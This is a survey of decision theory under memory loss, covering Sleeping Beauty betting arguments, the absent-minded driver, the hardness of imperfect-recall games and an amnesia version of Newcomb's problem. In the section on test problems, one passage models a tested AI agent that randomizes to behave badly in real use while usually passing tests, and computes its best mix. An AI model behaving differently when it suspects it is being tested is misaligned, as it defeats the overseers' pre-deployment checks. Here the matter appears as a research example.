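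The other two pairings count it once and lead to the right choice both times. They give different figures because the thirder who uses CDT values a single waking, while the halfer who uses EDT values the whole experiment. Beauty wakes 1.5 times on average, and $2.50 divided by 1.5 is $1.67. If we keep the gain at $10 and vary the loss on heads, accepting is a good policy as long as the loss is less than $20. The halfer who uses CDT accepts only if the loss is less than $10, while the thirder who uses EDT accepts losses up to $40.

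### Hitchcock's Dutch book

Missing a good bet costs a halfer money only on average. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, found a set of bets on which she is certain to lose, and took it as an argument for 1/3. In Briggs's statement of it, a bookie offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Bet at each waking | +$10 | −$10, twice |
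| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

On Sunday everybody gives heads a credence of 1/2, so the first bet is fair. A halfer who uses CDT also thinks the second bet is fair each time she wakes. If the bookie improves each bet by a few cents in her favor, she accepts them all and loses almost $5 however the coin lands.

These bets count against Beauty's credence only if she would still accept them knowing how the bookie operates. The scheme of the trader who follows a traveller into Shangri-La fails this test because he has to hide an earlier sale. Hitchcock's bookie can go to sleep when Beauty does, take the same drug, and offer her the bet whenever they wake. She then learns nothing from his offer about which day it is, and he could explain the whole scheme to her on Sunday.

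Joseph Halpern's proposed Dutch book against thirders fails the test. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins her $15 on heads and loses her $15 on tails. On Monday, she takes a second bet that loses her $20 on heads and wins her $10 on tails, which is fair if her credence in heads is 1/3. She loses $5 either way, but only if the bookie offers the second bet on Monday alone. If she knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses. If he also offers the bet on Tuesday, she wins $10 twice after tails and finishes $5 ahead.

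### How halfers have answered

A halfer can avoid Hitchcock's bets by using EDT. Arntzenius noticed in 2002 that EDT changes how Beauty should value a bet, and Draper and Pust applied the point to Hitchcock's argument in 2008. If Beauty takes accepting now as a sign that she accepts on both days, the waking bet is worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × (−$20) = −$5, so she refuses it. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer this way, arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem.

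This doesn't save Lewis's own version of the view. Lewis held that if Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to 2/3, because she has ruled out one of the two tails wakings. Draper and Pust constructed a Dutch book that exploits this rise. Suppose she pays $49 on Sunday for a ticket worth $100 if the coin lands tails. On Monday the bookie tells her the day and sells her a ticket worth $100 on heads for $66. She has paid $115 and will collect $100 however the coin lands. She buys each ticket only once, so EDT gives her no reason to refuse. These bets don't work against a double-halfer, a halfer whose credence in heads stays at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday.

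Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, defends the halfer who uses CDT and loses the money. In his version, Beauty may pay $40 at each waking for a ticket worth $100 if the coin landed heads. As a policy, buying loses $10 on average. But for a halfer who has just woken up, buying now is $10 better than not buying, whatever she does on the other day:

| Expected value for a halfer | Would buy on the other day | Would not buy on the other day |
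|---|---|---|
| Buys now | −$10 | +$10 |
| Does not buy now | −$20 | $0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma that Beauty plays against herself. Schwarz compares it to playing against a clone who will almost certainly choose as you do. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting, because your choice has no effect on the clone's. He argues that if defecting is rational, so is buying the ticket, and Beauty's losses don't show that anything is wrong with her beliefs. One reader objected that it can't be rational to take a bet that is sure to lose money. The reader came to agree that CDT requires taking it, but still rejected CDT.

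The comparison explains why a halfer who uses CDT can't reason her way out of buying. It is less convincing as a defence of her credence, since a thirder who also uses CDT values the ticket at $33.33, doesn't buy it, and loses nothing. Schwarz could reply that a mistaken credence is sometimes profitable. He agrees that Beauty should prevent both purchases if she can. On Sunday, that would be worth $10 to her.

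### Briggs: which pairings are safe

The chapter "Putting a Value on Beauty" in Briggs's thesis covers all four pairings and adds a Dutch book against thirders who use EDT. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, she takes one that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She loses $5 overall whether the coin lands heads ($15 − $20) or tails (−$15 + 2 × $5). A thirder who uses EDT thinks the waking bet is fair, because ⅓ × (−$20) + ⅔ × $10 = 0, but on Sunday she would have valued accepting it at −$5.

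Briggs then proves that thirders who use CDT and halfers who use EDT are immune to Dutch books, both in the original problem and in variants with other numbers of wakings. For each way W that things might have gone, let P(W) be its probability, leaving aside what day it is, let N(W) be the number of wakings it contains, and let X(W) be what the bet pays at each of them. Both kinds of agent accept a bet exactly when

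the sum, over all W, of P(W) × N(W) × X(W) is greater than 0

Thirders and halfers both weight bets by N(W), the number of times Beauty wakes in world W, but thirders include this factor in their credences and halfers include it in the stakes. Briggs's proof compares Beauty to an imaginary agent who bets only once, at correspondingly larger stakes. Paul Teller had already shown that such an agent can't be Dutch-booked, meaning sold a set of bets that guarantees a loss, if she updates by conditionalization. Briggs shows that any Dutch book against Beauty could be turned into one against the imaginary agent.

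A shorter argument explains why this works in Beauty's case. The sum is the ex ante value of accepting the bet at every waking. If every bet she accepts has a positive ex ante value, their total is also positive, so together they can't lose money on both heads and tails.

Briggs's proof assumes that accepting a bet is no evidence about how the coin landed and brings Beauty nothing beyond the stated payoff. It also assumes that she is certain to bet the same way at any two wakings she can't tell apart. This second assumption is plausible after a reset, but a halfer who uses EDT depends on it heavily. If Beauty thinks she might choose differently on the other day, perhaps because she decides partly at random, accepting now may raise the probability that she accepts on the other day by less than 1/2. In that case, the halfer who uses EDT will refuse the original $15 bet, as will the halfer who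 uses CDT. The thirder who uses CDT accepts it either way.

### Conitzer: rooms of different colours

The proof also assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty drops this assumption. A friend rolls a die and leaves a piece of coloured paper where Beauty will see it. The paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday if the roll is odd, and the reverse if it is even. She learns nothing about the coin or the day from the colour.

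The paper's color nonetheless changes a halfer's credence, at least on the usual version of the view. Before Beauty sleeps, the four combinations of heads or tails with an odd or even roll are equally likely. If she wakes to red paper, she can rule out heads with an even roll, which would have her wake only on Monday and see blue. Only one of the three remaining combinations has heads, so her credence in heads drops to 1/3. Blue paper would have the same effect. Beauty could also cause the drop herself by tossing a coin from her pocket ten times whenever she woke, since she would almost certainly get a different sequence each day. Briggs counts this against the halfer, and so, weakly, against EDT. John Pittard replied that halfers should look for a version of their rule that keeps the credence at 1/2.

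The coloured paper also creates a problem for the halfer's bets. If her credence in heads is now 1/3 and she still expects to bet the same way on both days, she values the $30 bet at +$3.33, just as a thirder who uses EDT does. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) uses this problem to construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss. To avoid the dispute about halfers' credences, he uses a variant in which Beauty always wakes on both days and, as before, doesn't remember on Tuesday that she woke on Monday.

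One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bookie offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room:

| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bet in a white or black room | −$24 | +$9, twice |
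| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1 on average, so everyone should accept it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. The two rooms might be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Each sequence contains exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3. If Beauty follows CDT, she values the second bet at ⅓ × (−$24) + ⅔ × $9 = −$2 and refuses it.

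If she uses EDT, she treats accepting in a white room as good evidence that she also accepts in a black one, because the two rooms are alike as far as the bet is concerned. The bet is then worth ⅓ × (−$24) + ⅔ × $18 = +$4, so she accepts, and for the same reason she accepts in black rooms too. Yet on Sunday she would have valued this policy at −$3. The calculation goes wrong because seeing white rules out black then grey, the one sequence in which accepting in a black room would have lost her money. She therefore counts the gains from accepting in black rooms but not the losses.

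Conitzer describes how a thirder who uses CDT might explain these results. On this account, EDT mistakenly counts the effects of a choice again at every similar waking, while halfers mistakenly fail to give more weight to outcomes with more wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. In the original problem, the wakings similar to the current one are exactly those she can't tell apart from it, so the two mistakes cancel out. Wakings in white and black rooms are similar, but she can tell them apart, so EDT's mistake is no longer canceled.

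Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable for an evidential decision theorist to deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she would do in a black one. If we see Kim being kind to somebody on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference. A brain scan could also show Beauty that colour has no influence on how she decides, and the argument needs only one such case. Her choices don't have to be perfectly correlated. With these payoffs, EDT recommends accepting whenever accepting in a white room raises the probability of accepting in a black one by more than 1/3.

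Defenders of EDT also can't answer Conitzer just by saying that it was never meant for people with damaged memories, because his argument has a version without memory loss. In that version, two Beauties who think alike share a bank account. One wakes in the white room and the other in the black one, possibly at the same time, and together they lose $2. Conitzer admits that a sure loss is less clearly a sign of irrationality when two people share it. He also allows that his argument may not apply to uses of EDT in which a choice is evidence about the environment and not about similar choices. But halfers who rely on EDT to escape Hitchcock's bets need it to treat a choice as evidence about similar choices, so Conitzer's argument is a serious problem for them.

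### Agreeing about the bet but not the credence

Hitchcock's argument for 1/3 also assumes that Beauty's credence should match the odds she considers fair. Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When betting odds and credences come apart*, reply that this is false. The two could differ even without memory loss. Suppose you bet on tails in an ordinary coin toss, and the bookie promises to double your winnings. You would accept a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins a nominal $10 on tails, even though your credence in heads is still 1/2. Beauty's second waking doubles her winnings in much the same way, so her willingness to bet doesn't reveal her credence unless we already know how she counts that waking.

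Briggs also looks at accuracy instead of money, using the squared-error measure that Schwarz applied to Shangri-La. Let x be Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes. Her expected total error over all her wakings is ½(1 − x)² + ½ × 2x², which is smallest at x = 1/3. Her expected average error per waking is ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is smallest at x = 1/2. The answer again depends on how we count the second waking. Briggs thinks that causal decision theorists should use the total and be thirders, while evidential decision theorists should use the average and be halfers. Briggs defends letting a belief about a coin depend on a theory of choice by arguing that the usual arguments for having numerical credences already rely on practical considerations.

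Others look for an answer in the theory of belief. Spohn defends 1/3. Schwarz argues that the answer depends on whether norms of rationality tie a person's present beliefs to her earlier ones, which is also what he and Hedden disagree about in Shangri-La. If there are such norms, he finds 1/2 the most plausible answer, and if there aren't, the answer is 1/3. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against Lewis's followers by supposing that Beauty dreams. While she is dreaming, her credence in heads is 1/2. Principles that Lewis's followers accept imply that it should fall below 1/2 when she learns that the experimenters have woken her today. Two further assumptions about what she believes in her dreams bring it down to 1/3.

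Beauty can decide how she wants to bet without settling this dispute. Halfers and thirders agree that on Sunday her credence in heads should be 1/2, and that tails would mean two bets. If she could leave herself binding instructions, both would tell her to accept the $15 bet and refuse the $30 one.

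## The absent-minded driver: choosing without knowing whether one has already chosen

The absent-minded driver, whom Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997, partly controls how often he faces his decision, whereas the number of times Sleeping Beauty wakes depends only on a coin toss. The driver is going home along a highway with two exits. The first leads into a disastrous area and is worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he takes neither, he has to stay at a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this when he sets out.

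If the driver could tell the exits apart, he would continue at the first and leave at the second, which would get him home with a payoff of 4. Since he can't, he has to do the same thing at both under any fixed policy. He gets 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he always continues, so no fixed policy gets him home.

He can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit. Suppose the coin tells him to continue with probability p. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The ex ante value is

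4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

| Probability of continuing (p) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante value | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1 |

The best policy is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3. It takes him to the disastrous area on 3 trips out of 9, home on 2 and to the motel on 4. The coin helps only because he tosses it afresh at each exit, so he sometimes acts differently at two exits he can't tell apart. Tossing it once before the trip would only pick one of the two fixed policies, and neither is worth more than 1.

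### A change of mind at the exit

Suppose the driver plans to continue at each exit with probability p = 2/3, and he comes to an exit. On 300 such trips, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times on average. His credence that he is at the first exit is therefore 300/500, or 3/5. In general, it is 1/(1 + p).

He now reconsiders p, assuming that he will use the new value at any exit he reaches. If he is at the first exit, the new value is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, he gets 4 by leaving and 1 by continuing, which comes to 4 − 3p. His expected value is

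3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 9/5, compared with 8/5 at p = 2/3. So the driver now wants to exit more often than he planned, even though he knew all along that he would come to an exit and his preferences haven't changed. As a policy chosen in advance, p = 1/3 has an expected payoff of only 1.

Part of the trouble is a mistake in the calculation. The credence of 3/5 assumes that he continues with probability 2/3. If he really used p = 1/3, he would reach the second exit on only one trip in three, and his credence in being at the first should be 3/4. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, credits Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry with pointing this out. If we let the credence change with p, the expected value at an exit becomes

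2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p)

This is highest at about p = 0.53, so he still wants to change his plan, though by less. The numerator is twice the ex ante value, so the shift away from p = 2/3 comes from the denominator, which is the average number of exits he reaches per trip. He is maximizing his average payoff per exit instead of per trip, and trips that reach both exits count twice. A thirder who uses EDT makes the same mistake when she bets as Sleeping Beauty. The mistake lowers the driver's average payoff from 1.33 to 1.28 per trip, and as Schwarz notes, someone could also charge him for switching coins.

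The conflict is starker if the driver has no coin. His best plan is then always to continue, so when he reaches an exit, it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. If he acts on this calculation, he will leave at the first exit and end up in the disastrous area.

### Aumann, Hart and Perry: controlling one exit at a time

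In Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis, which Schwarz describes, the driver controls only his current choice. When he considers changing it, he should assume that he still continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he continues at the first exit, he therefore reaches the second and gets an average of 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2.

| | At the first exit (credence 3/5) | At the second exit (credence 2/5) | Expected value |
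|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Continuing and leaving are worth the same, as is any random choice between them, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. He would have a reason under any other policy. With p = 1/2, for example, continuing now would be worth 2 and leaving 4/3, so he would want to continue. In general, the value of continuing minus the value of leaving is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is zero only at p = 2/3.

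Schwarz finds this unsatisfying because the driver is indifferent only if he is sure that he uses 2/3 at the other exit. He can work out that he would be just as indifferent there, so it is unclear why he should be sure of it. The same difficulty arises whenever game theorists recommend randomizing, because a player who is willing to randomize is usually indifferent between the actions. One answer is that the driver chose 2/3 before he left, and someone who departs from a plan only when he expects to gain will keep to it when he is indifferent.

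Schwarz's objection about the driver who has no suitable coin is harder to answer. Whatever this driver expects to do, he would rather do the opposite. If he expects to continue at every exit, he prefers to leave. If he expects to leave at every exit, he must be at the first one, and he prefers to continue, because he would then leave at the second and get home. Schwarz reports that Aumann, Hart and Perry called this case uninteresting, and he agrees with Piccione and Rubinstein that this isn't an adequate response.

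### Schwarz: counting trips instead of exits

Schwarz himself replies that the paradox depends on thirder credences. A halfer starts with the probabilities of whole trips. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches only one exit on a third of his trips and both exits on the rest. He reaches at least one exit either way, so reaching one is no evidence about which kind of trip he is on. He should therefore have a credence of 1/3 that he is about to leave at the first exit. He should split the remaining 2/3, which belongs to trips with two exits, evenly between the first exit and the second. His credence that he is at the first exit is then 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, instead of the thirder's 3/5.

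If he also uses EDT, he assumes he uses the same coin at both exits. He gets 0 on trips where he reaches only one exit and an average of 2 on trips where he reaches both, so his expected value is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, the same as before he set out. Schwarz shows that the two calculations agree for every p, so the driver never wants to change his plan.

But the halfer has to accept an odd belief about the coin. Suppose he sees a sign showing that he is at the first exit. Half of his earlier credence in being at that exit came from trips on which he leaves there, so his credence that he will continue is now only 1/2. Yet he hasn't tossed the coin, and he knows that it has a 2/3 chance of landing on "continue". A thirder's credence would be 2/3. The same feature of Lewis's view lets a bookie profit by telling Beauty that it is Monday.

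The halfer's reply also fails if he uses CDT in the usual way. Suppose he holds his choice at the other exit fixed at p = 2/3. Continuing now is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, and leaving is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, so he would abandon his plan and continue. Schwarz suggests that a causal decision theorist shouldn't hold the other choice fixed. Since p stands for what the driver does at any exit, including this one, he can't change his present choice while holding p fixed. A causal decision theorist could reply by using separate symbols for the choices at the two exits. Schwarz finds it unclear whether the driver's choice at one exit has the right kind of influence on his choice at the other.

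| Driver who set out with p = 2/3 | What he prefers at an exit |
|---|---|
| Thirder with CDT (Aumann, Hart and Perry) | Indifferent, so he keeps to the plan |
| Halfer with EDT (Schwarz) | p = 2/3 |
| Thirder with EDT | p ≈ 0.53 |
| Halfer with CDT | Continuing for certain |

The two replies agree on what the driver should do but not on why. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept the thirder's credence and deny that the driver can choose for both exits at once, while Schwarz rejects the credence and lets him choose for both. The driver's expected payoff is 8/5 on the first view and 4/3 on the second. Schwarz thinks this difference counts heavily against Aumann, Hart and Perry. Before the trip, a fair coin is worth 5/4 to the driver, but at an exit it is worth 3/2 or more by their formula, whatever he expects to do at the other exit. If his price for the coin changes in this way, somebody could make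 a sure profit by buying it from him and selling it back.

A thirder can explain the difference, because 8/5 is an average over exits, and trips with two exits count twice. The driver shouldn't treat it as a forecast of this trip's payoff. Schwarz concludes that anyone who applies decision theory to such a case should be a halfer, but that conclusion is too strong if a thirder can keep to the best plan by using CDT. Without a coin, though, the halfer who uses EDT has an advantage, because he continues and gets 1.

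Schwarz reports that every paper in the 1997 journal issue on the paradox favours keeping to p = 2/3. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to the other contributors that they meant to point out serious problems with the usual model of imperfect recall.

### Which pairings always endorse the best policy

In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues gave general versions of both credence rules, which Piccione and Rubinstein had already described under other names. Under *generalized thirding*, the agent's credence that it is at a given point is the probability of reaching that point, divided by the expected number of times it will be in a situation it can't tell apart from this one. For the driver, the credence of being at the first intersection is 1/(1 + p). Under *generalized double halving*, the agent first gives each complete course of events a credence equal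 to its probability divided by the probability of facing the decision at least once. It then splits that credence evenly among the times the decision comes up in that course of events.

An agent that combines double halving with EDT, or thirding with CDT, never wants to depart from the best ex ante policy while following it. Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to Oesterheld and Conitzer. It contradicts another of Schwarz's objections to Aumann, Hart and Perry, that their method fails if there is also a motel at the first exit. The payoffs are then 1 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for never leaving, and the best policy is to continue with probability 1/2 at each exit. A thirder at an exit has a credence of 2/3 that it is the first. Leaving has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and continuing has one of 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2, so he is indifferent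 and has no reason to change his plan.

Both pairings can also make an agent content with a bad policy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe a longer road on which the driver gets 6 if he continues twice and then leaves, and nothing otherwise. Suppose he plans always to leave. With CDT, he assumes that he is at the first exit and that if he continued now, he would leave at the next one and still get nothing, so he sees no reason to change. With EDT, he can consider using a fair coin at every exit, which is worth 6 × 1/8 = 0.75, so he wants to change.

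EDT always leads to the best policy when, as here, the agent has only one kind of situation to plan for, but it may not when there are two. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and has forgotten its first choice when it makes the second. It gets 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times and 0 otherwise. If it expects to choose left on one occasion, it should choose left on the other, whether it uses CDT or EDT. It then gets 1 instead of 2, and replacing the 2 with a larger number makes the loss as large as we like.

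### Finding the best policy is a problem about polynomials

The driver's ex ante value, 4p − 3p², is a polynomial, as it is in every game of this kind, because the probability of each outcome is a product of probabilities the agent chooses and probabilities fixed by chance. The p² appears because he can make the same decision twice. If an agent isn't absent-minded, no product includes two probabilities from the same decision, so its ex ante value is linear in the probabilities for each decision. With the rest of its policy fixed, it can therefore always do as well with a definite choice as by randomizing.

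Tewolde and colleagues also show how to turn a polynomial into a game. For example, suppose the polynomial is 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z are between 0 and 1. A fair coin selects one of the two terms, and the agent makes a left-or-right decision for each time a variable appears in that term. If the coin selects 2x²y, the agent makes the x decision twice, without knowing whether it has already made it. It gets a payoff only if it goes left every time. The payoff is 4 for the first term and −6 for the second, twice the coefficients, because each term is selected half the time. If x, y and z are the probabilities of going left at their respective decisions, the game's ex ante value is the original polynomial.

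The equivalence explains why Aumann, Hart and Perry's method works. The slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p, which is also the numerator of their formula for how much better it is to continue than to leave. In general, a thirder who uses CDT is content with a policy exactly when no small change in its probabilities would increase the ex ante value at a rate above zero. Mathematicians call such a policy a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. The best policy is always a KKT point. The policy of always leaving on the longer road is also one, because a small chance p of continuing adds only about 6p² to the ex ante value, and the slope of 6p² is zero at p = 0.

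A halfer who uses EDT is satisfied with a policy only if no change to the probabilities for the present decision, large or small, would increase the ex ante value while the rest of the policy stays the same.

### How hard the best policy is to find

If an agent has perfect recall, a computer can find its best policy in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. Without perfect recall, even deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless one also exists for a large family of difficult problems.

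Tewolde and colleagues prove one version of this with logical formulas. Each formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. They turn the formula into a game in which chance picks a clause and the agent assigns true or false to each of its three variables in turn. The agent gets 1 if the clause is true. When assigning a value to A, the agent doesn't know which clause it is in or what it has assigned to other variables, so it must treat A the same way in every clause. A policy with an ex ante value of 1 therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. This agent never faces the same decision twice, so forgetting facts is enough to make the problem hard.

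It is easier to find a policy that the agent merely has no reason to abandon. The 2024 paper compares the cases, with errors measured relative to the range of payoffs:

| Goal | Tiny error allowed | Moderate error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any policy reaches a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a policy that satisfies a halfer with EDT | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
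| Find a policy that satisfies a thirder with CDT | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of search problems that computer scientists also believe to be hard, and PLS contains CLS. The two positive results for EDT, that the search belongs to PLS and that it takes polynomial time with a moderate error, assume a limit on the number of actions at each decision. Without that limit, finding such a policy is probably hard even with a moderate error. Tewolde and colleagues asked in 2023 whether its easier search is a reason to prefer CDT with thirding for some purposes. It might be for an agent with little computing time, but the search is easier partly because it may stop at a worse policy.

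Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that a finite game with several players and imperfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The 2024 paper illustrates this with a penalty kick. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first pick. She can score only if the two picks match. If either player favours a side, the other can exploit it, so in equilibrium both would have to choose each side half the time. But the shooter's picks would then match only half the time. She would do better to pick the same side twice, which the goalkeeper could then exploit.

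### Test problems and algorithms

Until recently, researchers studied such problems with pen and paper. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of test problems of three kinds and ran several algorithms on 61 of them. The largest problems they report have decision trees with more than 20 million points.

In *simulation* problems, someone tests an artificial agent before putting it to use, and the agent can't tell a test from real use or remember earlier tests. In one example, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly in real use, 1 for behaving well in real use, and nothing if it ever behaves badly in a test. There are at most two tests, and each takes place with probability 4/5. If the tester decides on the second test only after the agent has passed the first, always behaving badly has an expected payoff of 2, and always behaving well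 has a payoff of 1. The agent's best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which has an expected payoff of about 2.43. Like the driver, it gains by randomizing because it may have to make the same decision more than once.

*Detection* problems resemble the game Battleship. The agent searches a grid or network for hidden groups, remembering its hits but forgetting its misses, so it may search an empty location again. Tewolde and colleagues have in mind systems that must delete private information, such as a medical program that looks for suitable blood donors and is not allowed to keep the records of people it rejects. The third kind is randomly generated decision trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

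They first tried Gurobi, a commercial program that, if it finishes, finds the best policy to within a small error. They compared it with methods that search only for KKT points. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that increases its value fastest. AMSGrad also adjusts its step sizes based on earlier slopes. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have been than the current policy, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant, RM⁺, resets negative totals to zero.

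| Method | Problems on which it finished | Problems on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM⁺ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Most runs had a limit of four hours. Gurobi finished only on small problems. On a simulation problem with about 13,000 points, it took over four minutes to find a policy that RM⁺ found in a second. On a simulation problem with about 4 million points, gradient descent took 45 minutes and RM⁺ took 7, and they reached the same value.

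Tewolde and colleagues say that regret matching often outperforms gradient descent by orders of magnitude. In their main results, the largest gap in run time between the basic versions is about sixteenfold on any single problem that both finished, though gradient descent also ran out of time on some problems that regret matching solved. AMSGrad, a closer competitor, finished on more problems than either version of regret matching, but often with a lower value. It also benefited from tuning, since its reported result is the best from 27 combinations of settings, while regret matching needs no such tuning.

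In the main results, Gurobi finished only on the small problems, and the faster methods also found the best policy on those. On three of the random problems, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a better policy than any other method returned. On one of these, its policy was worth 0.69, compared with 0.65 for the best of the others.

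## Newcomb's problem with an amnesia drug in place of the predictor

An amnesia drug can produce the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, which involves no memory tampering. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick published the first philosophical analysis of it in 1969. Suppose Ana faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor that is nearly always right has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both.

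One-boxers point out that almost everyone who takes only the opaque box leaves with $1,000,000, while almost everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and either way Ana gets $1,000 more by taking both.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates the expected payoffs for a predictor that is right with probability R. Under EDT, taking one box is worth R × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. If R is 0.9, these come to $900,000 and $101,000. EDT recommends one box whenever R is greater than 0.5005. CDT recommends both boxes for every R.

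### Two entries and a drug

The amnesia version, which comes from internet forums, has no predictor. Ana enters the room twice, and a drug prevents her from knowing whether she is on her first or second entry. She gets no money from the first entry. If she takes only the opaque box that time, the experimenter puts $1,000,000 in it for the second entry, and if she takes both boxes, he leaves it empty. The other box holds $1,000 on the second entry in either case. Ana knows these rules.

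Suppose she takes only the opaque box with probability p each time:

| First entry | Second entry | Ana goes home with | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | p² |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | p(1 − p) |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 | p(1 − p) |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | (1 − p)² |

The ex ante value, in dollars, is

p²(1,000,000) + p(1 − p)(1,001,000) + (1 − p)²(1,000) = 999,000p + 1,000

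Ana's expected payoff is highest at p = 1, so she should always take one box. Her first choice affects only whether she gets the million, and her second only whether she gets the thousand, so neither choice changes what the other is worth. The p² terms therefore cancel, and tossing a coin doesn't help her, although it helps the absent-minded driver.

CDT now agrees with EDT. Since both entries take place whatever Ana does, halfers and thirders alike give each of them a credence of 1/2. If this is the first entry, taking one box causes the experimenter to put the million in the box. If it is the second, taking one box costs her $1,000. The advantage of one box is therefore

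0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

She gets this figure whatever she expects to do on the other entry, so she can't get trapped in a bad policy, as she could when Tom asked her for money twice. The figure is half of the $999,000 she gains by always taking one box instead of always taking both, because CDT values one entry at a time and there are two.

The drug is essential to this result. If Ana found out she was on her second entry, she would know that the experimenter had already filled the box or left it empty, and under CDT she should again take both.

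### Rehearsing the subject and erasing the rehearsals

The blogger jack described a similar experiment in April 2009, after seeing a memory-impairing drug suggested on Wikipedia. This version keeps the predictor. She drugs the volunteer, rehearses the experiment with him several times, and bases her prediction on what he does. She also keeps him drugged during the real trial so that he can't tell it from the rehearsals. jack argues that the volunteer should assume he is probably in a rehearsal, and so take one box.

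With a single rehearsal, this is the calculation Ana has just made. With several, it also matters how the predictor combines the results. Suppose she runs three rehearsals and predicts whichever choice the volunteer makes in most of them. His credence that he is in a rehearsal is then 3/4, but if he expects to take both boxes on all the other occasions, changing his choice once won't change the majority. CDT tells him to take both boxes, and he gets $1,000. Being in a rehearsal gives him a reason to take one box only if his choice in that rehearsal might change the prediction.

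Neal calculates the best policy for a predictor that goes by the majority of three simulations, and the same calculation applies to rehearsals. If the player takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 3p² − 2p³. The best p is about 0.99983, so the player should take both boxes roughly once in 6,000 times. Taking both boxes this rarely almost never changes the majority, and it earns an extra $1,000 when it happens in the real trial. On average, this policy earns eight cents more than always taking one box.

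### Is it the same problem?

A player who never randomizes gets the same amount from the drug as from a perfect predictor: $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. If she tosses coins, the comparison depends on how the predictor treats people who do. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, imagines one that works out the player's p and then fills the box with probability p. This leads to the same formula as the drug. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes. A still more capable predictor might foresee how the coin will land. For a player who decides by tossing a fair coin, the results are:

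| | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and two entries | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $500,500 |
| Predictor fills the box with probability p | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $500,500 |
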